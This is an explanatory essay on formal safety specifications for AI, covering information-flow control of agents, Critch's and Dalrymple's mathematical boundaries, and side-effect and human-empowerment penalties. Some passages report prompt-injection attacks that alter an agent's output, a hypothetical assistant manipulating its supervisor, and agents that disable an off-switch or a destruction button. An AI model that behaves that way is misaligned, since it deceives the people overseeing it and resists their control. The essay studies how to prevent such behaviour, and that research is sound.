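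Some systems ask the user when the labels don't settle a case. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES and 24 per cent for an agent that asks before every action with serious consequences. A user can also vouch for a whole email once instead of approving ten actions that follow from it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for private data, because whether it is right to release the data depends so much on the situation. They also note that people who get too many requests start approving them without much thought.

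### A warning and a manipulation

Suppose an assistant reads the sensor on a robot's brakes and may send the supervisor either "Stop the robot" or "Keep it running". An honest assistant sends the first message if the brakes are failing and the second if they are fine, while a treacherous one does the opposite.

Both assistants use the same sensor, channel and two messages, and each conveys at most one bit. Swapping the messages doesn't change which inputs affect the output or how many bits get through. A rule that refers only to those things must therefore permit both assistants or forbid both. The same goes for manipulation without a lie, such as a true report about the brakes worded to frighten the supervisor into giving the assistant control of the building.

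The specification can distinguish the two assistants only if it defines what the messages mean. An engineer can write those definitions by hand for two fixed sentences, much as the shop could prove that its refund display matched the customer's record. For free text, she would need a model of how people understand and react to what they read.

The tests of FIDES included a mild version of this problem. Some attacks changed the agent's text without changing its actions or revealing anything private, and Costa and colleagues didn't count these as real successes. In one of their examples, an email could instruct the second model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would send it. A stricter policy could require every part of a message to come from trusted sources, but then the agent couldn't summarise email from strangers.

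An information-flow rule can make some manipulation harder. If nothing in a user's personal history may affect what a chatbot writes to her, the chatbot can't use her fears or debts to choose the words most likely to sway her. But the same rule would also prevent a pharmacy's chatbot from warning her that a medicine contains something she is allergic to.

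## Boundaries around people and organisms

Information-flow rules rely on people to write labels, for example by marking a file as private, but a living cell's membrane separates its inside from its surroundings without any label. Some researchers hope that every living thing, including a person, has a boundary of this kind that a machine could find in any accurate model of the world. A rule against breaking through such boundaries might then protect people even in a model without the category "person".

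### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, described the goal in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions) is that some set of features of finite traces in the world model meets four conditions:

- People can understand the features.
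- Each feature has a value of zero or less.
- We can be reasonably confident that if all the values are close to zero, humanity will very probably avoid extinction and comparable catastrophes.
- It is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the values to zero using technology that is scientifically within reach.

Protecting somebody's hearing is a simpler case because it requires only a volume limit of, say, 80 decibels, and no understanding of music. The feature could be min(0, 80 − L), where L is the loudest level in the trace, in decibels. It is zero for a concert that never exceeds 80 decibels and −20 for one that peaks at 100.

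Dalrymple hoped to protect human survival with a property that demands more than "don't kill everyone" but much less than all the moral principles people would endorse on reflection, and he thought boundaries might provide it. In *Reframing inner alignment*, written the same month, he wanted a core safety property that would imply at least nonfatality "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies". A world model might have strange variables, and an update might replace them, but the model would still contain probabilities and causes. If those are enough to define a boundary, the definition should survive the update.

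### A cell in salty water

The mathematical definition comes from Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Critch divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts (the letters have new meanings here):

- V, the interior, or "viscera"
- A, the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls, such as a person's hands and voice
- P, the passive boundary, which the surroundings mostly control, such as her eyes and ears
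- E, the environment, meaning everything else

In statistics, a *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once one knows the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Critch requires A and P to form an approximate blanket, with influence going out through A and coming in through P. Two quantities measure how much gets past it:

**infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)**

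**exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)**

I is mutual information, in bits. Infiltration is how much knowing an organism's present environment would add to a prediction of its next interior and actions, if one already knew its present interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, from the interior to the perceptions and environment. Critch combines the values over time, for instance by averaging them.

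Suppose the water around a cell is salty or fresh at random, with equal probability at each step. A sensor in the cell's membrane shows what the water was like one step earlier, and the interior copies the sensor one step later. The sensor's state fully determines the interior's next state, so infiltration is zero. The salt still affects the interior, but only through the sensor, which is part of P.

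Now suppose the membrane leaks at random in one step out of ten, and that the interior takes on the water's state directly when it does. The interior then differs from the state predicted from the sensor in 5 per cent of steps, since the water and the sensor agree half the time. Infiltration is H(0.05) − ½H(0.1) = 0.286 − 0.234, or about 0.05 bits, where H(p) is the uncertainty about an event of probability p. A permanent hole would raise it to 1 bit. If a scanner outside an intact cell recorded the interior's state at every step, exfiltration would be 1 bit.

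A blanket alone doesn't make something alive, since a rock also has fairly clear boundaries, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* points out. Critch also requires the interior and boundary to follow a *decision rule*, which takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The organism's decisions must keep this arrangement going, and the organism survives as long as the rule still describes its behaviour well.

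The rule can't refer to E, so infiltration makes it less accurate. One of Critch's measures of error is how surprising the real behaviour is to someone who relies on the rule. By that measure, the best possible rule's average error equals the infiltration.

### When a crossing is not a violation

Organisms also open their boundaries on purpose, and a crossing violates a boundary only if it overrides the organism's own decision rule. In Critch's example, two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex's rule leads it to open its boundary. If Alex does so without disrupting Bailey's rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

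This serves as a formal stand-in for consent, and a limit on infiltration can't replace it. Suppose the cell has no leaks but opens a pore in one step out of ten, on its own schedule. Water gets in as often as it did through the random leak, but infiltration is 0.1 bits, about twice as high, because anyone who knows A knows when the pore is open. A limit strict enough to rule out the leak would also stop the cell from feeding. A verifier therefore needs the decision rule, which somebody has to extract from the world model.

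Even then, the rule only describes what the organism will do, not whether a person's decision was informed and free, as valid consent requires. Cells often take in viruses themselves, and a swindler can get a woman to hand over her savings by saying whatever her decision rule responds to. Critch's definition may still identify the virus as a threat, because the infection soon destroys the cell's rule. The woman's rule is intact after the swindle, so under this definition there is no violation. The same applies to the worker who lets the robot come close because she is afraid of her supervisor.

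One suggestion is to forbid very capable AIs from communicating with people at all, and to have a weaker AI reject any action that could carry a message. But the weaker AI would have to recognise meaning as people do, so the guarantee would again rely on the assumption that AIs and people share concepts.

Dalrymple discussed consent in a dialogue published in February 2024, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. Preventing this would require what he calls "boundary protocols", Critch's fuller vision of how organisms may interact. Dalrymple considered them strictly better than boundaries alone but didn't yet see how to work out the mathematics.

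### Light, speech and rare events

Light and speech normally reach a person through her eyes and ears, so they count as perception rather than infiltration. But other influences, such as radio waves, pass through her body without involving her senses, and her brain's electrical activity leaks out. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore never quite zero, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

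The result also depends on the length of a time step. If one records the intact cell's state only at every second step, the water's present state determines the interior's next recorded state, because the sensor has time to pass it on. Infiltration is then 1 bit, the same as for a cell with a permanent hole. Similarly, if a step lasts a second, a spoken word can reach the listener's brain from the air within one step. Critch didn't think the resolution of time was crucial to the definition, but the cell suggests that it matters a great deal. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple calls a single global clock "clearly inadequate" and prefers a model that records only the causal order of events.

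Infiltration is an average over possible histories, so it also depends on how likely each history is. If the water is salty in only one step out of 1,000, a permanent hole produces just 0.01 bits of infiltration, less than the occasional leak did in changeable water. If the water is never salty, the hole produces none. A bullet can kill, but most people are never shot, so bullets would add very little to the average infiltration across their boundaries.

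An engineer could give dangerous events a higher probability in her model, but she would have to decide which events to include. Some researchers prefer to define boundaries by intervention, which means asking how the inside would change if somebody altered something outside. This method would reveal the hole even in fresh water, but only if somebody thought of adding salt.

### Finding somebody who moves

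*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's objection to defining an agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and a worker turns left if the aisle ahead is blocked and right if it isn't. No fixed set of regions contains all of her and nothing else. A set that covers both routes includes empty air, and a set that omits either route may not contain her after she turns. A model could instead have a variable that follows her wherever she goes, but defining that variable requires having already identified her, so the blanket is no longer needed.

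John Wentworth replied that a blanket doesn't have to be a fixed set of regions. It can be any variable that makes the inside and outside independent, such as the temperature of her skin, wherever her skin is. Demski accepted that this undermined the general argument, but noted that such variables don't automatically come with causal arrows, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. To give a guarantee, a machine that has variables only for regions of space would also need to work out which regions currently contain her skin.

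Philosophers have raised a related doubt about the neuroscientist Karl Friston's use of Markov blankets to explain where organisms and minds end. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that the mathematics supports only the first kind, and that claims about real boundaries rest mainly on extra metaphysical premises.

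Critch built the definition independently of Friston and applies it to a complete description of the world rather than a simplified model. No verifier could use a complete description, so an engineer would have to look for Markov blankets in a simplified model and then argue for a bridge principle, the claim that those blankets match real people.

*Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) adds that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, whereas organisms and their surroundings continually affect each other. Critch avoids part of this problem by comparing each moment with the next, but the result can then depend on how far apart the moments are, as it does for the cell.

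### Whose boundaries count

Even a perfect method for finding boundaries would pick out many things besides people. Critch's definition is meant to cover any living system, from a bacterium to humanity as a whole, and his examples of boundaries include fences and national borders. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, which defends the use of Markov blankets, concludes that a mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes objects outside the body. A worker's boundary might then include her notebook and sit inside her employer's boundary.

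These boundaries can conflict. An antibiotic protects a patient by destroying bacteria, and a worker who resigns may weaken a company. Dalrymple says he mainly means the boundaries of humans and, to some degree, those of animals, plants, nations and institutions. Somebody has to list these boundaries and rank them, and some entries will be controversial. A reader of the dialogue asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much alcohol one may serve somebody before violating theirs.

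If the list includes "humans", a machine still has to pick out the human boundaries from all the others. That is probably easier than finding people in raw video. A machine that had found the organisms in a warehouse would include the kneeling worker even if she looked like a crate, and people could then label a fairly short list of candidates. The method would reduce the need for shared concepts but not remove it. Dalrymple's main plan doesn't depend on an alien world model, since he intends people to help create the model's categories.

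### Would people survive?

Respecting boundaries rules out many ways of killing people, but not all. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple expected such a rule to cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary. This gap is acceptable if the aim is only to prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe. The same discussion includes a harder case, in which an AI runs the entire economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops. Everybody starves, although nothing has broken through anyone's boundary.

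A defender of boundaries replied that the AI would have broken a promise. On this view, people planned their lives around its support, so withdrawing it takes something from them and violates their boundaries. This may be right as ethics, but it abandons the original definition, because mutual information between a body and its surroundings doesn't show who promised what. The specification would need a separate account of promises. The reply also doesn't help if the AI never promised anything.

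Dalrymple gives a better answer, agreeing that boundaries aren't enough for safety and that the specification would also need requirements such as clean air and clean water. Engineers could state many of these in physical quantities, and requiring a minimum food supply would cover the case of the AI that stops working. But they would still have to think of everything people need to survive. The hypothesis requires a sufficient list that people can understand, and nobody has shown that one exists.

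The critic in that discussion doubts that any finite set of prohibitions could ensure survival, and points out that violating a boundary is sometimes right, for example to kill Hitler in 1940. The defender considered minimising the total number of violations instead, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. It would also allow an AI to attack one person to protect two others. Dalrymple's 2022 plan avoided this at first, while the AI was building its infrastructure, by scoring only the AI's own impact on the features. An AI under that rule wouldn't attack anybody to prevent other violations, but it wouldn't be penalised for letting them happen either.

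In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI governed by standard versions of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions, need not be especially safe. Moral behaviour and safe behaviour can differ, and he would put safety first where a catastrophe is possible. His argument supports Dalrymple's decision to specify safety separately from the rest of morality. It also means that a prohibition's moral appeal is poor evidence that obeying it will keep people alive. For example, an AI that violated no boundaries could still offer people such enjoyable company that they stopped having children.

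### Work since 2024

Progress on the mathematics seems to have been slow. In 2024 a workshop on mathematical boundaries brought together researchers from fields such as category theory and artificial life. In a retrospective, one of the organisers, Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, said the problems remained open and that they were looking for ways to fund further work.

In March 2024, Dalrymple marked his 2022 plan as largely outdated. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue with Vals, he said that individuals are difficult to identify in general and that treating them as separate is only an approximation, though an important one. He thinks language models have already learned from human literature a fairly good explanation of what it means to be good. He still wants formally verified software and hardware, but he now puts much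 more trust in concepts that machines have learned from people.

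## Limiting side effects without naming what is valuable

A rule about boundaries can protect people only if somebody has found them in the model. Some researchers have tried to avoid that step by limiting an AI's *side effects*, the changes it makes to the world beyond what its task requires. They hope an AI that keeps most things recoverable will also spare whatever people value, even if nobody has listed it.

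Most of the experiments took place in *gridworlds*, simulated floors divided into squares. For example, a robot on a floor with two rows of three squares might start at the top left and have to reach the top right, with a vase in the square between them. The direct route takes two moves but breaks the vase, while the detour through the bottom row takes four and leaves it intact.

### Counting what stays reachable

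Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for making states harder to reach:

**d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))**

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, and the sum runs over all N states x. R(s; x) is the highest achievable probability of reaching x from s, optionally discounted by the number of steps.

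In the example, a state records the robot's square and whether the vase is intact. The robot can be in five squares while the vase stands in the sixth, and in any of the six once the vase is broken, so there are 11 states. At first the robot can reach all of them. After it breaks the vase it can reach only six, so the penalty without discounting is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour has no penalty. If the robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each move, the direct route is worth 0.2 points more than the detour before the penalty, and the robot will take the detour if the penalty's weight is more than 0.44.

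Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. An engineer writing a specification could instead limit the total penalty for each trace. A verifier could check that limit without using any concept of a vase or of value.

An older method measured only whether the robot could return to its starting state, so breaking a hundred vases counted the same as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared it with relative reachability in a gridworld where the robot has to push a box aside, either to the right or into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The robot can't return to the exact starting state either way. With the older measure, it pushed the box into the corner and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score. With relative reachability, it scored close to 1.

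### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In *attainable utility preservation*, a designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and the robot pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them:

**penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|**

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and "nothing" means doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the values for doing nothing, multiply it by a weight λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

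The auxiliary goals can be random. Suppose each goal gives each of the 11 states a random number of points between 0 and 1. If travel time doesn't matter, the robot's best possible score on a goal is the highest number of points among the states it can still reach. There is a 5/11 chance that the vase is intact in the highest-scoring state, in which case breaking the vase lowers the robot's best possible score. With five random goals, there is a 95 per cent chance that breaking the vase lowers this score for at least one of them. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals, but found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their test.

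Among several methods tested in five gridworlds, attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome in all five, the original form of relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learning robot in two. One gridworld tested whether the robot would disable its off-switch. A robot that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch improves its ability to achieve nearly all of them. Attainable utility preservation penalizes increases in that ability as well as decreases, so the robot left the switch alone. A version that learned without a model of its surroundings disabled the switch, because it compared effects only one step ahead.

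These worlds were tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die, and concluded that both methods needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, derived from a network trained on observations from random exploration.

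*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives a statistical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but somebody has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

### What counts as doing nothing

Both penalties need a baseline, and a bad choice can make the robot do strange things. Krakovna and colleagues tested three:

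- **The starting state.** A conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes it off the belt.
- **A world in which the robot never acted.** The robot earns points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase keeps incurring a penalty. The robot collects its points and puts the vase back on the belt.
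- **A world in which the robot did nothing for one step.** The robot now pays for each action only once, and both kinds of odd behaviour disappear. To catch delayed damage, one also has to compare what would happen later if the robot did nothing from then on.

The third baseline still requires a definition of "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the car crashes in the baseline, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

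Suppose the robot in the example is already rolling towards the vase. If "nothing" means cutting the motor, the vase will break anyway, so breaking it scores 0. If "nothing" means braking, the same collision scores 0.45. Under the first definition, attainable utility preservation would penalise the robot for steering away, because doing so preserves options that would otherwise disappear. The engineer has to choose between these definitions, just as she had to choose a default action to define harm.

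### Options that people keep

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the robot can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. If the robot locks a worker in a storeroom and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could before, so the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, can measure the worker's options instead. It is the capacity of the channel from her actions A to later states S′:

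**E(s) = max I(A; S′)**

I is mutual information, which also measures infiltration across a boundary, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over her actions. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can bring about. A worker who can get to any of 16 places has 4 bits of empowerment, and one who can get to only two has 1 bit.

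The empowerment formula does not distinguish useful options from useless ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two ways a robot might treat a person who has one of four goals and three steps to achieve it. In the first, the robot blocks all four goals but gives her seven switches that do nothing useful. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, she can achieve any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches instead.

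Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore count goals. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version of the metric from a list of axioms:

**power of person h = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ**

C(g) is the probability that a person would reach goal g if she were pursuing it, discounted for delay. The robot doesn't have to know which goal she has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, with 2 as the suggested value, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 2 × 1² = 2, which is 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each reachable with probability ½, and gives 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

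The total for a population is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·power), where ξ sets how much extra weight the metric gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1 and two people who each have 1 bit of power, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0.

In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated human from the place she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

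Heitzig and Potham's 2026 analysis of simple cases is less reassuring. They predict that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped people reach more goals. They call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

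People still have to choose the robot's model of how humans behave when they pursue a goal, and decide who counts as a person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant can increase its user's empowerment while reducing a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite tests in which this happened in 27 to 56 per cent of the generated environments. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the total would help, but the assistant would then have to recognise her as a person.

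Somebody also has to choose the goals. To avoid this, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the model as a possible goal, but then the useless switches count again. Seven switches can reach 64 patterns in three steps, which is worth 6 bits if one ignores delay, whereas the helpful robot makes only five states reachable, worth 2.3 bits.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains assistants to help people reach important decision points, which the method identifies from a language model's uncertainty. The result depends on whether the model is uncertain at the points where the person has a real choice.

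### One vase, five scores

The state variables matter at least as much as the goals. This table gives the undiscounted relative reachability penalty, summed over the whole trip, for both routes past the vase. It uses the stepwise baseline and varies only the model.

| What the model records | States | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's square | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Also whether the vase is intact | 11 | 0.45 | 0 |
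| Also which of four ways the intact vase faces | 26 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Instead, which of 20 patterns the shards lie in | 125 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Instead, which squares have permanent wheel marks | 72 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the penalty doesn't account for the vase. In the third, the robot can turn the vase while it is intact, so there are more states to lose. In the fourth, it can rearrange the shards, so the vase is broken in most of the states, and breaking it seems to add almost nothing to the penalty. In the last row, the detour marks more squares than the direct route, so the robot gets a lower penalty for driving through the vase.

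The formula only counts states, so renaming the variables would not change the score, unlike in the example of the machine with "fow" instead of "fast". The score does change when somebody splits states, merges them or leaves something out.

Human power has the same sensitivity if every state is a goal. Suppose a worker takes over the robot by remote control after it has passed the vase. If we again ignore delay, the broken vase reduces her power by 0.87 bits in the second model but by only 0.06 in the fourth. Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that single-state goals would cause problems when somebody refined the model.

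### Would a broader set help?

An engineer might include so many goals and variables that no single choice matters much. Experiments by Turner and colleagues support this approach for goals. Damage to one thing usually interferes with many unrelated aims, so even a few random goals can be enough to detect the damage.

Adding more random goals only improves the estimate of an average over the states in the model. If every goal depends only on the robot's square, even a million goals would leave the vase out of the measure. In the model with wheel marks, random goals would on average also favour the direct route, because the detour puts more states out of reach.

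Including more variables reduces the risk of leaving something out, but it also brings in countless changes that nobody minds, and there is no reason to expect these to cancel out. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest auxiliary goals related to the robot's work, such as handling vases and keeping the floor clean. Either approach would probably solve the problem with the wheel marks, but only by adding information about what people value, supplied by a person or by a machine that has learned it.

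The reply is most convincing for very large losses. An explosion that destroyed the warehouse would make an enormous number of states unreachable in most models that describe the building and its contents. Even then, the score depends on what the model records in detail. If a model recorded the position of every brick in the rubble but nothing about the intact warehouse except that it was standing, blowing it up would score close to zero.
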